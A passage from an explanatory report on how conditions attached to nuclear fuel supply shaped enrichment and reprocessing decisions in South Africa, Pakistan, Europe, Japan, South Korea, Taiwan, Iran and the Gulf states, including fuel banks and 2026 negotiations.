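| South Africa's larger plant | Plan for 5 million SWU a year, 1975 | No US licences for Koeberg fuel, 1978 | 300,000 SWU a year, for Koeberg |
| Pakistan's centrifuges | Khan's laboratory, July 1976 | Canada leaves in December 1976, France in 1978 | Highly enriched uranium in the 1980s |
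| Karachi fuel | Laboratory work, 1973 to 1975 | Canada leaves, December 1976 | Pilot plant in 1978, first fuel in 1980 |

Both governments wanted to enrich uranium themselves before the cut-offs. South Africa chose enrichment over a reactor project while its American supply was secure, and Pakistan wanted a weapon that no supplier would have sold it. Pakistan had shown much less interest in independence for its civil reactor at Karachi. It had done some laboratory work, but it ran the reactor entirely on Canadian fuel until Canada stopped supplying it.

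A cut-off can still redirect, enlarge or slow a programme that it did not cause. The American halt gave South Africa's enrichment plants a civil purpose, and the French one may have led Pakistan to concentrate on centrifuges. After Canada withdrew, Pakistan built a fuel industry from a few laboratory studies. This is the critics' strongest evidence from either country, but fuel for a safeguarded natural-uranium reactor is the least dangerous of these products.

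The independent programmes were expensive for what they delivered. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, South Africa's enrichment process never had a chance of competing commercially. Pakistan's Karachi plant produced very little power for its size, which *Some issues associated with Pakistan's Karachi Nuclear Power Plant (KANUPP)* (Mian 2000) attributes at least partly to bad management, and Pakistan eventually asked Canada for help in keeping it running. Pakistan also continued to buy larger reactors from abroad. According to World Nuclear News' *Pakistan plans fuel testing facility*, China built all six that were operable in late 2025 and supplied the fuel for the first.

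## US allies: Western Europe and Japan built fuel plants, South Korea and Taiwan gave them up

The United States also sold nuclear fuel to governments it was defending. Western Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all relied on American enrichment for at least some of their reactors, and all set out to enrich uranium or separate plutonium themselves. Western Europe and Japan built the plants, while South Korea and Taiwan gave up their plans under American pressure.

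### Europe's enrichment companies came before the American conditions

The US government built three enrichment plants in the 1940s and 1950s to make bomb material, then used them to make fuel for sale. From the late 1950s to the mid-1970s, these plants supplied most of the enriched uranium for commercial reactors outside the communist countries. GAO's *Evaluation Of Selected Features Of U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Law And Policy* (1980) describes the long-term sales as a nonproliferation tool because they reduced other countries' need for their own plants and gave Washington leverage.

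Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in March 1970 to develop centrifuges together and formed Urenco the following year. France chose gaseous diffusion and in 1973 set up Eurodif, whose partners came to include Belgium, Italy, Spain and Iran. Each partner promised to buy a share of the output from a plant in France. Several European countries also signed contracts for Soviet enrichment in the early 1970s.

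American terms became less attractive while these plans took shape. Under the old contract, the United States promised all the enrichment a reactor needed for up to 30 years, and the customer could order more at 180 days' notice. In late 1972 the government stopped offering long-term contracts for nine months, and in September 1973 it announced stricter ones. A customer now had to sign eight years before the first delivery, make an advance payment, and pay for fixed quantities over ten years whether it took them or not. American utilities got the same terms. The government made the change for commercial reasons, as it wanted firmer demand and a contract that private enrichment companies could later use.

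The Arab oil embargo that autumn set off a rush to order reactors. By July 1974 the US government had sold all the capacity of its plants, and in August it closed its order book and kept it closed until July 1978.

The Europeans already wanted their own industry and a second source of fuel before American terms changed. Centrifuges also offered a commercial opportunity, since they needed about 5 per cent of the electricity that diffusion did. The United States closed its order book too late to explain the founding of either company, though its new contract terms may have encouraged Eurodif's partners. Fear of shortage mattered more afterwards, when the two companies were looking for customers and the United States, the largest seller, was taking no new orders.

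Objections to nonproliferation conditions came last. GAO concluded that the United States had already lost much of its leverage by the time it tightened its policy. Some customers did cite the 1978 Act and the Carter administration's campaign against plutonium as reasons to buy elsewhere. They also obtained a clause in American enrichment contracts that let them cancel free of charge if the United States later added export conditions by law. The customers who asked for this protection were still buying American fuel.

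The American share of reactor exports fell early too. American companies won 85 per cent of export orders up to 1972 and 42 per cent over the next three years, according to *Overview of Nuclear Export Policies of Major Foreign Supplier Nations* (Hylander, 1977). The enrichment market changed more slowly because contracts were long. In 1979 the United States still had contracts for about 71 per cent of the enrichment that other countries needed, and its Department of Energy expected that share to fall to 43 per cent by 1990.

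The feared enrichment shortage did not occur. In December 1975 American officials forecast that their plants would have to supply 26 million SWU in 1980. By June 1980 they had cut the figure to 11.2 million, and they planned to use only 36 per cent of their capacity the following year. Some Eurodif partners had promised to buy more than they needed and had to stockpile the surplus or try to resell it. Urenco started much smaller, with about 75,000 SWU of capacity in 1977, and added machines as it won orders. By 2022 it was the world's second-largest enricher.

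GAO did not consider the new European plants a clear loss for nonproliferation. Having several suppliers made other countries' fuel supply more secure than it had been under an American monopoly, so they would find it harder to justify building their own plants. Joint ownership also meant fewer plants and made misuse less likely. But Khan took centrifuge designs from Urenco to Pakistan, so independent production in safe countries still helped the technology spread.

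### Consent over used fuel, and the Tokai plant

American conditions caused more friction over reprocessing. The United States had a right to approve the reprocessing of much of the fuel it supplied, and the 1978 Act sought to extend that right. Several large customers had already signed contracts with the British and French reprocessing companies. The Carter administration treated some requests as a "last resort", expecting the customer to show that it was about to run out of storage for used fuel. It also failed to say publicly when it would claim the right, for example over fuel that had passed through several countries' plants. GAO found that this uncertainty influenced some decisions not to buy American fuel or services.

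The condition therefore cost the United States business, but it did not cause European reprocessing. Britain had operated its Windscale plant since 1964, and France already reprocessed power-reactor fuel at La Hague. The United States and EURATOM did not settle the dispute until the 1990s, when a new agreement gave the Europeans long-term consent to reprocess.

Japan faced the same problem earlier and more urgently. It had built its first reprocessing plant at Tokai, with French help, to handle 210 tonnes of used fuel a year, and planned to start it in 1977. Most of its fuel came from the United States, so it needed American agreement to reprocess it. In April 1977 President Carter announced that the United States would indefinitely defer commercial reprocessing, and he urged other countries to do the same. The United States had always held the right of approval, but Japan had built the plant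 expecting approval, so in practice the change worked much like a retroactive condition.

A joint US-Japanese team of scientists looked for a compromise. Hylander reported a tentative deal that would let Japan reprocess American fuel for two years. The two governments announced it in September 1977, with a limit of 99 tonnes. In return, Japan put off building a plant to turn the plutonium into oxide and agreed to study methods that would leave it mixed with uranium. The governments repeatedly extended the arrangement until a new agreement in 1988 gave Japan advance consent to reprocess for decades.

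American pressure changed how Japan handled its plutonium and gave Washington a regular say in it, but Japan kept the plant. Japan planned to build breeder reactors, which gave it a plausible civil use for the plutonium.

Japan built far less enrichment capacity than it planned, even though the United States did not ban it from enriching. In 1980 it was running a pilot centrifuge plant of 50,000 SWU a year and planned to make 5.5 million SWU a year by 1995, about half of its forecast new demand. In 2022 its capacity was still below 100,000 SWU a year. Japan had the engineers and the permission to enrich uranium, but it probably could not compete with cheap imports.

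### South Korea cancels the French plant

South Korea wanted plutonium for a weapon. The United States withdrew an infantry division from the country in 1971, and members of Congress pressed for further withdrawals. Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* lists this among President Park Chung-hee's motives for seeking a bomb. Burr (2017), in *The United States and South Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, dates the first American intelligence on the programme to the autumn of 1974. According to a secret report to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, described in the Wilson Center's *The United States and South Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976*, Park told his scientists to build bombs by 1977.

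South Korea planned to buy a pilot reprocessing plant from France but had no pressing civil need for one. According to a State Department cable from the dispute, the US had not yet licensed the first fuel shipment for Kori-1, South Korea's first power reactor. The country therefore had no used power-reactor fuel to reprocess.

The 1975 *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott*, two National Security Council staff members, set out a plan for approaching Seoul. The US ambassador would warn South Korea that the plant could jeopardise American nuclear assistance, especially a pending Export-Import Bank loan for a second reactor, Kori-2. He would also offer South Korea a share in a possible multinational reprocessing plant for East Asia.

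South Korea decided to go ahead anyway. American officials then proposed a more specific threat, according to a document published by the National Security Archive. If South Korea persisted, the administration would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in credits for Kori-2 and refuse to let South Korea reprocess American fuel. The threat was more believable because two members of Congress had already postponed hearings on the loan and Senator Abraham Ribicoff had publicly attacked the French sale.

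The lost credit might not have been enough to change Park's mind. If South Korea had borrowed the same sum elsewhere at an interest rate three percentage points higher, for example, it would have paid about $7.5 million more a year. The Nautilus Institute reports that Washington also threatened to break the security alliance, and South Korea had no comparable substitute for American military protection.

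After South Korea joined the NPT in 1975, Lodal and Elliott asked Kissinger whether to continue the pressure or take the milder option of relying on the treaty, IAEA safeguards and export controls. The administration continued the pressure. This amounted to denying South Korea the plant, since no safeguards it could accept would have satisfied Washington. The United States made its supply of reactors and fuel conditional on South Korea giving up the plant.

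Washington also needed the other suppliers' cooperation. France was willing to see the sale end but would not cancel it on its own, and Canada put conditions on its reactor contract to stop South Korea from reprocessing the fuel, according to Geopolitical Monitor's *The Secret History of South Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Program*. Kissinger assured his diplomats that the United States did not want to shut French companies out of South Korea's market for reactors and fuel fabrication. History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* attributes the result to French and Canadian cooperation as well as American pressure.

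South Korea dropped the plant in January 1976, but Park remained interested in nuclear weapons. Historians cannot say exactly when the programme ended, because few South Korean documents are available. In 2004 South Korea admitted to the IAEA that its scientists had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium with lasers in 2000.

### Taiwan needed more than one intervention

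Taiwan had bought a 40-megawatt research reactor from Canada, similar to the one that made the plutonium for India's 1974 explosion. Taiwan's reactor started up in 1973, and its nuclear research institute was building a small reprocessing laboratory. In 1976 the United States suspected that Taiwan was preparing to separate plutonium and demanded that the work stop. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised that September that Taiwan would not reprocess.

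American officials did not rely on this promise. In 1977 they pressed Taiwan to dismantle the laboratory and temporarily shut down the reactor. In 1978 they intervened again because they suspected Taiwan was researching enrichment, and Chiang gave new assurances.

A decade later the institute was building another facility that could separate plutonium. Its deputy director, Chang Hsien-yi, had been passing information to the CIA, and he left for the United States in January 1988. Washington then made Taiwan close the research reactor for good and removed its heavy water.

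The United States could be this intrusive because Taiwan's power stations used American reactors and fuel, and because few other governments would sell Taiwan weapons. Washington kept this leverage even after ending diplomatic relations in 1979. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) uses Taiwan and South Korea to argue that dependence on the United States makes the threat of sanctions effective. But Taiwan resumed sensitive work after the first interventions, so dependence was not enough to make it keep its promises without close American monitoring.

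### Why the outcomes differed

| | Western Europe | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dependence on American fuel in the mid-1970s | High but falling | High | High for its first reactors | High |
| Dependence on American protection | High for West Germany | High | Very high | Very high |
| Industrial capacity | Working plants and its own technology | A finished reprocessing plant | A planned purchase | A research reactor and a small laboratory |
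| Other suppliers | Its own companies and the Soviet Union | Britain and France for reprocessing | France and Canada, which cooperated with Washington | Very few |
| Did Washington suspect a weapons programme? | Not in Urenco's or Eurodif's plants | No active programme | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Kept enrichment and reprocessing | Kept both | Cancelled the plant | Dismantled the laboratory, then closed the reactor |

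American forces defended West Germany and Japan too, so dependence on American protection does not distinguish them very well from South Korea and Taiwan. Washington could in theory have threatened all four with large sanctions, but it was much less likely to impose them on West Germany and Japan, which lowered s, the expected penalty in the decision rule. Only South Korea and Taiwan had good reason to think the United States might impose them.

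Suspicion of a weapons programme probably explains most of this difference. A South Korean bomb could have provoked a war involving American troops, so Washington had more reason to risk a quarrel with Seoul than with Tokyo over the Tokai reprocessing plant. South Korea's plans also looked more suspicious because it wanted to reprocess before it had run a single power reactor, while Japan had a large reactor programme that might use the plutonium.

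The stage of construction also mattered. South Korea only had to give up a purchase, whereas Japan would have had to abandon a finished plant. Europe was even harder to pressure because it had its own technology and could buy enrichment services from the Soviet Union. In its 1978 dispute with EURATOM, the United States settled for a promise of talks.

These factors overlap too much for four cases to show how much each one contributed. For example, fear of American abandonment was part of why South Korea and Taiwan wanted weapons, and also part of why they gave way, because they still depended on the protection that remained.

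### South Korea asks again

South Korea went on to build a large nuclear industry without enrichment or commercial reprocessing. It now operates 26 reactors, which supply nearly 30 per cent of its electricity, and has built four in the United Arab Emirates. As its industry grew, it asked for both technologies.

South Korea and the United States began talks on a new nuclear cooperation agreement in October 2010. *Rethinking the U.S.-South Korea 123 Agreement in a New Strategic Era* (Orta, 2026) describes South Korea's case for enriching uranium and reprocessing used fuel. The country depended on imported enriched uranium, was running short of storage for used fuel, and thought that offering fuel would help it sell reactors. It also resented that Japan had American consent and it did not. The United States objected partly because North and South Korea had promised in 1992 not to have enrichment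 or reprocessing plants. North Korea had repeatedly broken that promise, but American officials wanted to preserve it for future talks. In 2013 the chief American negotiator, Robert Einhorn, described the position as "not now" rather than "no, never".

The agreement that took effect in November 2015 followed that formula. It allows South Korea to enrich uranium only if both governments agree in writing through a joint commission, and only to below 20 per cent uranium-235. An opening statement in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing *Reviewing the Civil Nuclear Agreement with the Republic of Korea* (2015) wrongly treated this ceiling as permission to enrich. South Korea did get advance permission to send American-supplied used fuel abroad for reprocessing, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Republic of Korea Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* explains. It can also carry out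 the first step of pyroprocessing, a way of treating used fuel that Washington regards as reprocessing. The two countries began a ten-year joint study of the remaining steps. The agreement runs until 2035, with a possible five-year extension.

The White House went further in November 2025, when it said after a summit between Presidents Donald Trump and Lee Jae Myung that the United States "supports the process that will lead to" South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful uses. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States pledges support for enrichment, reprocessing, and naval reactors* (2025) quotes the qualification that this must be consistent with the existing agreement and American law. South Korea therefore still needed written consent before it could enrich. Trump also approved South Korea's plan for nuclear-powered submarines.

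South Korea says it wants the fuel plants only for economic reasons. Davenport (2025), in *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing*, notes that South Korean politicians are still debating whether the country should have nuclear weapons, and that former president Yoon Suk Yeol had suggested it might need them. Lee has not called for nuclear weapons. The 2015 agreement forbids military use of the material it covers, which complicates the submarine plans. South Korean officials plan to use uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent and seem to expect to get it from abroad. In September 2026 South Korea told the IAEA that it wanted to discuss special safeguards arrangements for the submarine fuel, according to The Korea Times' *Time to turn ROK-US agreement into action* (2026).

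The fuel talks have hardly moved, and supply that was once conditional on nonproliferation has become entangled with trade. American and South Korean officials opened the talks in June 2026 and planned a second round for July, but by October they had not set a date (*Korea expects faster progress in security talks with US following investment announcement*, The Korea Times, 2026). South Korea had promised 350 billion dollars of investment in the United States as part of the same package. Ji (2026), in *Seoul’s deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington*, reports that South Korea's National Security Office blamed delays in the investment projects for holding up the security talks, even though neither promise legally depended on the other.

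In early December the talks had still made no progress, but South Korea's ambassador in Washington, Kang Kyung-wha, expected them to resume. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Washington's response to Cabinet reshuffle restrained but positive, Seoul’s U.S. envoy says* reports that she hoped the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December, where Lee was due to meet Trump, would give the talks momentum. A South Korean official warned that the Democrats, who had just won both houses of Congress, might be harder to persuade on enrichment and reprocessing.

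South Korea also has more to bargain with than it did in 1975. The United States wants to quadruple its nuclear capacity by 2050, and an American official told reporters in October that the country needed experienced Korean companies to help. The United States is also willing to let Saudi Arabia enrich uranium, which has given South Korea a new grievance. The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) argues that this willingness makes the old refusal harder to defend.

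South Korea's restraint therefore looks like a long postponement. It has gone half a century without a commercial enrichment or reprocessing plant, but it never stopped wanting the option, and Washington has now said it supports that aim. The delay still greatly benefited the United States. In 1975 a military ruler wanted plutonium for a bomb, whereas today an elected government under full-scope safeguards is asking for permission and has not started building without it. Taiwan's restraint may last longer, since it shut its last operating power reactor in May 2025 and has little commercial use for a fuel plant unless it returns to nuclear power.

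## Iran and the Gulf states: fuel offered in place of enrichment

South Korea and Taiwan gave up their fuel plants largely because they depended on American protection and risked losing it. Iran no longer had that protection after its 1979 revolution, so governments that wanted it to stop enriching offered it fuel, reactors and relief from sanctions. The United States proposed a similar bargain to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, offering civil nuclear cooperation in return for a promise not to enrich. The UAE agreed and Saudi Arabia refused. Such an offer can remove the reason to enrich only if the recipient wanted enrichment for fuel and believes the fuel will arrive.

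### Eurodif, Bushehr and the suppliers that withdrew

Iran bought into Eurodif, the French-led enrichment company, in 1975. It held an indirect share of 10 per cent, lent about 1 billion dollars towards the plant in southern France, and later paid another 180 million for future enrichment. In 1979 Iran's revolutionary government stopped the payments and cancelled the enrichment contract. When Tehran later asked for uranium, France answered that the contract had lapsed, and Iran never received any enriched uranium from Eurodif. The two governments settled in 1991, and Iran got back about 1.6 billion dollars.

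The power station at Bushehr, on the Gulf coast, has a similar history. KWU, the West German company that later won Argentina's Atucha II contract, was building two reactors there when the revolution began. It stopped work in 1979 after Iran missed payments, and Iraq bombed the unfinished buildings during the 1980–88 war. West Germany then refused to let KWU return. Under American pressure, Argentina cancelled the sale of fuel-making equipment to Iran in 1992, Russia cancelled the sale of a centrifuge plant in 1995, and China cancelled the sale of a uranium conversion plant in 1997. Russia did agree to finish one Bushehr reactor, which first supplied the grid in 2011.

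Iran joined the NPT in 1970 and accepted full-scope safeguards in 1974, so it already met the main condition of the 1978 Act. Washington's policy toward Iran in the 1980s and 1990s was therefore mostly denial, and Iran could not have obtained the equipment by accepting more inspectors.

Iranian officials have cited this history ever since to argue that a foreign contract does not guarantee fuel and to explain why they bought equipment in secret. They have a point about the suppliers that withdrew in the 1990s, but they usually leave out their government's part in ending the Eurodif contract.

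### Why fuel does not explain Natanz

Iran began centrifuge research in 1985. In 1987 it bought drawings and sample parts from Abdul Qadeer Khan's network, and it bought many more parts in the mid-1990s. It hid the work from the IAEA until an exiled opposition group exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002.

These dates fit the supply explanation, since Iran had lost both Eurodif and Bushehr by 1985. But it had no working power reactor then and would not have one for another 26 years, so the loss from a cut-off (L in the decision rule) was close to zero. Iran was also at war with Iraq, which was using chemical weapons against it.

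The plant was also much too small to replace imports. Iran planned about 50,000 centrifuges at Natanz, and in late 2013 it was running about 9,000. Those machines provided about 8,000 SWU a year, at roughly 0.9 SWU each, or 7 per cent of what the one-gigawatt reactor in the earlier example needs. Enriching natural uranium for one bomb takes only about 5,000 SWU.

There is also direct evidence of weapons work. The IAEA concluded in December 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some activities continued afterwards. It found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies, and found no credible sign of such work after 2009.

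Other governments nevertheless tried to persuade Iran to give up enrichment by offering it fuel. Britain, France and Germany made an offer in August 2005. In June 2006 they joined China, Russia and the United States in a broader one, which included help with light-water reactors and a reserve of up to five years' fuel under IAEA supervision. Russia separately proposed a jointly owned enrichment plant on Russian soil. Iran rejected all three proposals. A government worried mainly about fuel should have found the five-year reserve attractive, although it might have distrusted the Russian proposal, which closely resembled Eurodif. Iran had owned a share of that foreign plant too and received nothing from it.

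### The Tehran Research Reactor and the 2009 swap

Iran did have one real fuel shortage, at the Tehran Research Reactor, which makes medical isotopes. The United States supplied the 5-megawatt reactor in 1967 and stopped fuelling it after the revolution. Argentina later converted it to run on uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent and delivered about 116 kilograms of it in 1993. By 2009 Iran expected to run out of fuel within a year or two, and in June it asked the IAEA to help it buy more.

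The Obama administration saw a chance to get uranium out of Iran. In Vienna that October, negotiators discussed a plan for Iran to send Russia 1,200 kilograms of its uranium enriched to 3.5 per cent, in one shipment by the end of the year. Russia would enrich it further, to 19.75 per cent, France would make it into fuel, and Iran would receive about 120 kilograms roughly a year after the shipment.

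The quantities were fair, because Iran would have given up almost exactly as much uranium as the fuel required. If the leftover uranium is about as rich as natural uranium, each kilogram enriched to 19.75 per cent takes (19.75 − 0.71)/(3.5 − 0.71), or 6.8 kilograms, enriched to 3.5 per cent, so 120 kilograms of fuel needs about 820 kilograms. Iran stored its uranium as a fluoride gas, and 1,200 kilograms of that gas contains about 810 kilograms of uranium.

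The parties disagreed over the sequence. Iran would have handed over more than two-thirds of its uranium stock and then waited a year for France to deliver the fuel. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad seemed willing, but his conservative and reformist rivals both attacked the plan. Iran instead asked for a simultaneous exchange on its own territory, beginning with 400 kilograms. That would have protected Iran against a repeat of the Eurodif dispute, but it would have defeated the American purpose, because the fuel would take a year to make and Iran would keep enriching in the meantime. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, suggested that Turkey hold the uranium until the fuel was ready, and Iran refused.

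On 9 February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to just under 20 per cent at Natanz. Brazil and Turkey then revived the fuel swap, and on 17 May they announced an agreement with Iran in Tehran that kept the original figure of 1,200 kilograms, although by then this was a smaller share of Iran's low-enriched uranium.

| | Vienna draft, October 2009 | Tehran declaration, May 2010 |
| --- | --- | --- |
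| Iran's stock of 3.5 per cent uranium (as gas) | about 1,750 kg | about 2,400 kg |
| What Iran would send abroad | 1,200 kg, to Russia | 1,200 kg, to Turkey, remaining Iran's property |
| What Iran would keep | about 550 kg | about 1,200 kg |
| Uranium-235 in what it kept | about 13 kg | about 28 kg |
| Fuel in return | about 120 kg in about a year | 120 kg within a year |
| Enrichment to 20 per cent | Not yet begun | Under way, with no promise to stop |

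The first plan would have left Iran with about half of the IAEA's 25-kilogram threshold for a weapon, and the second with slightly more than the threshold, before losses in further enrichment. The United States rejected the agreement, and on 9 June the UN Security Council imposed new sanctions, with Brazil and Turkey voting against. Both had reason to feel misled, because in April President Obama had written to Brazil's president encouraging a transfer of 1,200 kilograms, to be held in Turkey.

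### A failure of supply, or a pretext?

Iran first asked to buy fuel, but nobody offered a sale without conditions. It had not enriched above 5 per cent before the fuel swap failed. In 2011 Ahmadinejad said that Iran would stop enriching to 20 per cent if it could buy the fuel, and the United States did not test the offer. Critics of conditional supply can therefore fairly claim that the terms attached to the fuel helped lead Iran to the more dangerous 20 per cent enrichment.

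But enriching at home was a poor way to refuel the reactor. Iran could not yet make the fuel plates, and loaded its first home-made ones in 2012. Natanz at first made about 3 kilograms of the gas a month, containing 2 kilograms of uranium. At that rate, Iran would have needed five years to match what the swap would have supplied in one. Iran then moved most of the work to Fordow, a plant inside a mountain that it had kept secret until September 2009, and tripled the rate. By January 2014 it had made about 448 kilograms of gas, containing two and a half times the uranium in the proposed fuel. Enriching uranium to 20 per cent also takes roughly nine-tenths of the separative work needed to reach weapons grade.

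The shortage therefore probably explains when Iran began enriching to 20 per cent and how it defended that decision at home and abroad, but not how far it later enriched. Iran suspended 20 per cent enrichment in January 2014 in return for limited relief from sanctions. The 2015 nuclear agreement capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent, and the United States abandoned the agreement in 2018. In 2021 Iran returned to 20 per cent and later went to 60 per cent, a level the research reactor could not use.

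An unconditional sale in mid-2009 would have been a low-risk experiment, because the fuel would have contained about 24 kilograms of uranium-235, already sealed in plates and under inspection. Iran might have enriched to 20 per cent anyway, but it would have found that much harder to justify.

### Fuel banks

A fuel bank is meant to make the promise of supply credible without relying on any one government. The IAEA's bank, at Ust-Kamenogorsk in eastern Kazakhstan, began with a $50 million pledge, financed by Warren Buffett, in 2006. Governments contributed about $100 million more, including $10 million from the UAE. The bank received its uranium in late 2019. It holds 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to up to 4.95 per cent, which contains about 61 tonnes of uranium. That would supply the reactor in the earlier example, which uses 25 tonnes of uranium a year, for almost two and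 a half years.

An IAEA member can buy from the bank if it meets these conditions:

- An exceptional event has interrupted the supply to its power reactors, and it cannot find uranium on the market or from another government.
- It has a full-scope safeguards agreement in force, and the IAEA has found no diversion of declared material.
- The IAEA's board is not considering any problem with its safeguards.
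- It pays the market price in advance.

The director general, rather than the politically divided board, decides whether a buyer qualifies. The buyer may not enrich the uranium further or pass it on without permission, but it does not have to give up enrichment of its own.

When several fuel-bank proposals came before the IAEA board in 2009, many developing countries suspected that the rich countries' offer of guaranteed fuel would turn into a ban on new enrichment plants. The board approved the IAEA bank in December 2010 with no votes against, but Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, which had all built enrichment plants, abstained.

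No country is known to have drawn on the bank. Russia keeps a similar reserve of 120 tonnes at Angarsk, and the United States also has one. Their disuse is weak evidence about whether they reassure anyone, because the commercial market has worked for almost every buyer. The bank also would not have helped in several of the cases described earlier. It holds enriched gas rather than finished fuel, so it could not have supplied Karachi's natural-uranium reactor. The governments most likely to lose their supply for political reasons also often do not qualify for the bank. India would have failed the safeguards condition, and so would Iran from 2003 onwards.

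### The Emirati promise

The UAE announced in 2008 that it would not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. It wrote the promise into a domestic law and into its 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, and it accepted the Additional Protocol, an IAEA agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. American officials came to call these terms the "gold standard". In December 2009 the UAE ordered four large reactors from South Korea, and the last began commercial operation in 2024.

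The UAE did not rely on the American promise alone. In 2012 its nuclear company signed contracts worth about 3 billion dollars with six suppliers of uranium, conversion and enrichment, including Urenco and companies from France and Russia. Having several suppliers lowered L in the decision rule. The UAE also had no enrichment plant and no staff who would resist closing one, so it gave up only the option of building one.

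The 2009 agreement also lets the UAE ask for talks on changing its terms if the United States gives better terms to another Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons.

Nuclear Engineering International's *US greenlights Saudi nuclear deal* explains that American law requires a right of consent over what a partner does with American material and technology. The law does not require the partner to renounce enrichment. The article wrongly says that all earlier partners, including South Korea, had to accept a ban on enrichment. South Korea's 2015 agreement left enrichment to a joint decision. Only the UAE and Taiwan have given the United States a binding promise not to enrich.

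### Saudi Arabia holds out

Saudi Arabia has discussed nuclear cooperation with the United States since 2008, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). It refused to accept a ban on enrichment or the Additional Protocol, and the two governments signed an agreement on 22 July 2026 that includes neither.

The 30-year agreement does not let Saudi Arabia start enriching uranium. Ynet's *US intelligence warns Saudi Arabia has not ruled out nuclear weapons* cites American press reports that the kingdom would import its fuel at first while the two governments spent two years studying whether a Saudi enrichment plant made economic sense. If they decided it did, American companies and their foreign suppliers would build and run the plant without sharing the technology. The plant would enrich uranium to 5 per cent, and a further study would cover enrichment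 to 20 per cent.

Saudi Arabia will probably struggle to justify enrichment in the economic study. It has no power reactor, and in the earlier example, even a country with one would find domestic enrichment worth the money only if the yearly chance of a supply cut-off exceeded about 11 per cent. A government that insists on the option anyway presumably values something besides the fuel, perhaps prestige, equality with Iran or a head start on a bomb. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has said since 2018 that his country would seek a nuclear weapon if Iran got one.

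The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) objects most strongly to the absence of an Additional Protocol. The agreement provides for bilateral inspections, but they appear to cover only sites where the two countries work together. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, considers the arrangements satisfactory. An American-run plant would protect centrifuge designs from the Saudis better than a sale would, but the centrifuges would still be in Saudi Arabia, where a future government could seize them.

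The Trump administration's main defence is that Saudi Arabia would otherwise buy from China or Russia. This is Gheorghe's argument about competing suppliers, and it may well explain why Riyadh got better terms than Abu Dhabi. But the UAE can now ask for the same terms, and the South Koreans have already complained of a double standard.

The agreement was not yet in force in early December 2026. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026), Congress's review was due to end on 13 December. The two governments could then bring the agreement into force by exchanging diplomatic letters. Senate Democrats were planning a vote to stop it, but they were unlikely to succeed because both houses would have to vote against it and President Trump could veto the result.

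WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote* reports that Trump had also demanded that Saudi Arabia first normalise relations with Israel, which the kingdom refuses to do without a clear path to a Palestinian state. The text he sent to Congress contains no such condition. Two accompanying letters remain classified. According to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), the agreement will probably take effect, but the incoming Democratic Congress could make it difficult to carry out.

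### Iran after the attacks

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and began attacking the country again on 28 February 2026. The first campaign destroyed or badly damaged every enrichment plant known to inspectors, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, just before the bombing. The IAEA has never inspected it and does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material.

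The agency also cannot find or verify 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which has already undergone most of the enrichment needed for a bomb, or 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels (*Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, The Business Times). At 60 per cent enrichment, the 440.9 kilograms contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's threshold for a weapon. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council. Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the United States is threatening to attack it.

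Negotiations had stalled by early December. Fighting had eased after a ceasefire in April, but a memorandum the two sides agreed in June soon collapsed, mainly over shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. In November, the Saudi channel Al Arabiya reported that Washington had accepted a Qatari and Pakistani proposal to let Iran enrich to 3.67 per cent, the limit in the 2015 agreement. In April, the White House had called any Iranian enrichment a red line (Weiss 2026, *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran*). Al Arabiya cited unnamed sources, and days later Iran's foreign ministry denied that it was discussing nuclear details at all (*Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately*, Sputnik 2026). Trump has since said he no longer wants a deal, according to BOL News' *UN chief says US attack on Iran was a miscalculation*.

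Foreign fuel has kept one Iranian site, Bushehr, open to inspectors. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that they visited it in September 2026 but could not enter any other facility. Bushehr runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, according to Daily Excelsior's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. Iran has worked on centrifuges for more than three decades, but its only nuclear power station still depends on imported fuel.

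## What studies of many countries find

Histories of single countries can show when a government decided to enrich uranium, but not how often supply conditions lead buyers to that decision. They also concentrate on countries that built their own technology. Political scientists have tried to correct for this by comparing many countries, but most count weapons programmes rather than fuel plants, and measure how much technology a country received rather than the terms attached to it.

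### Can a country enrich without help?

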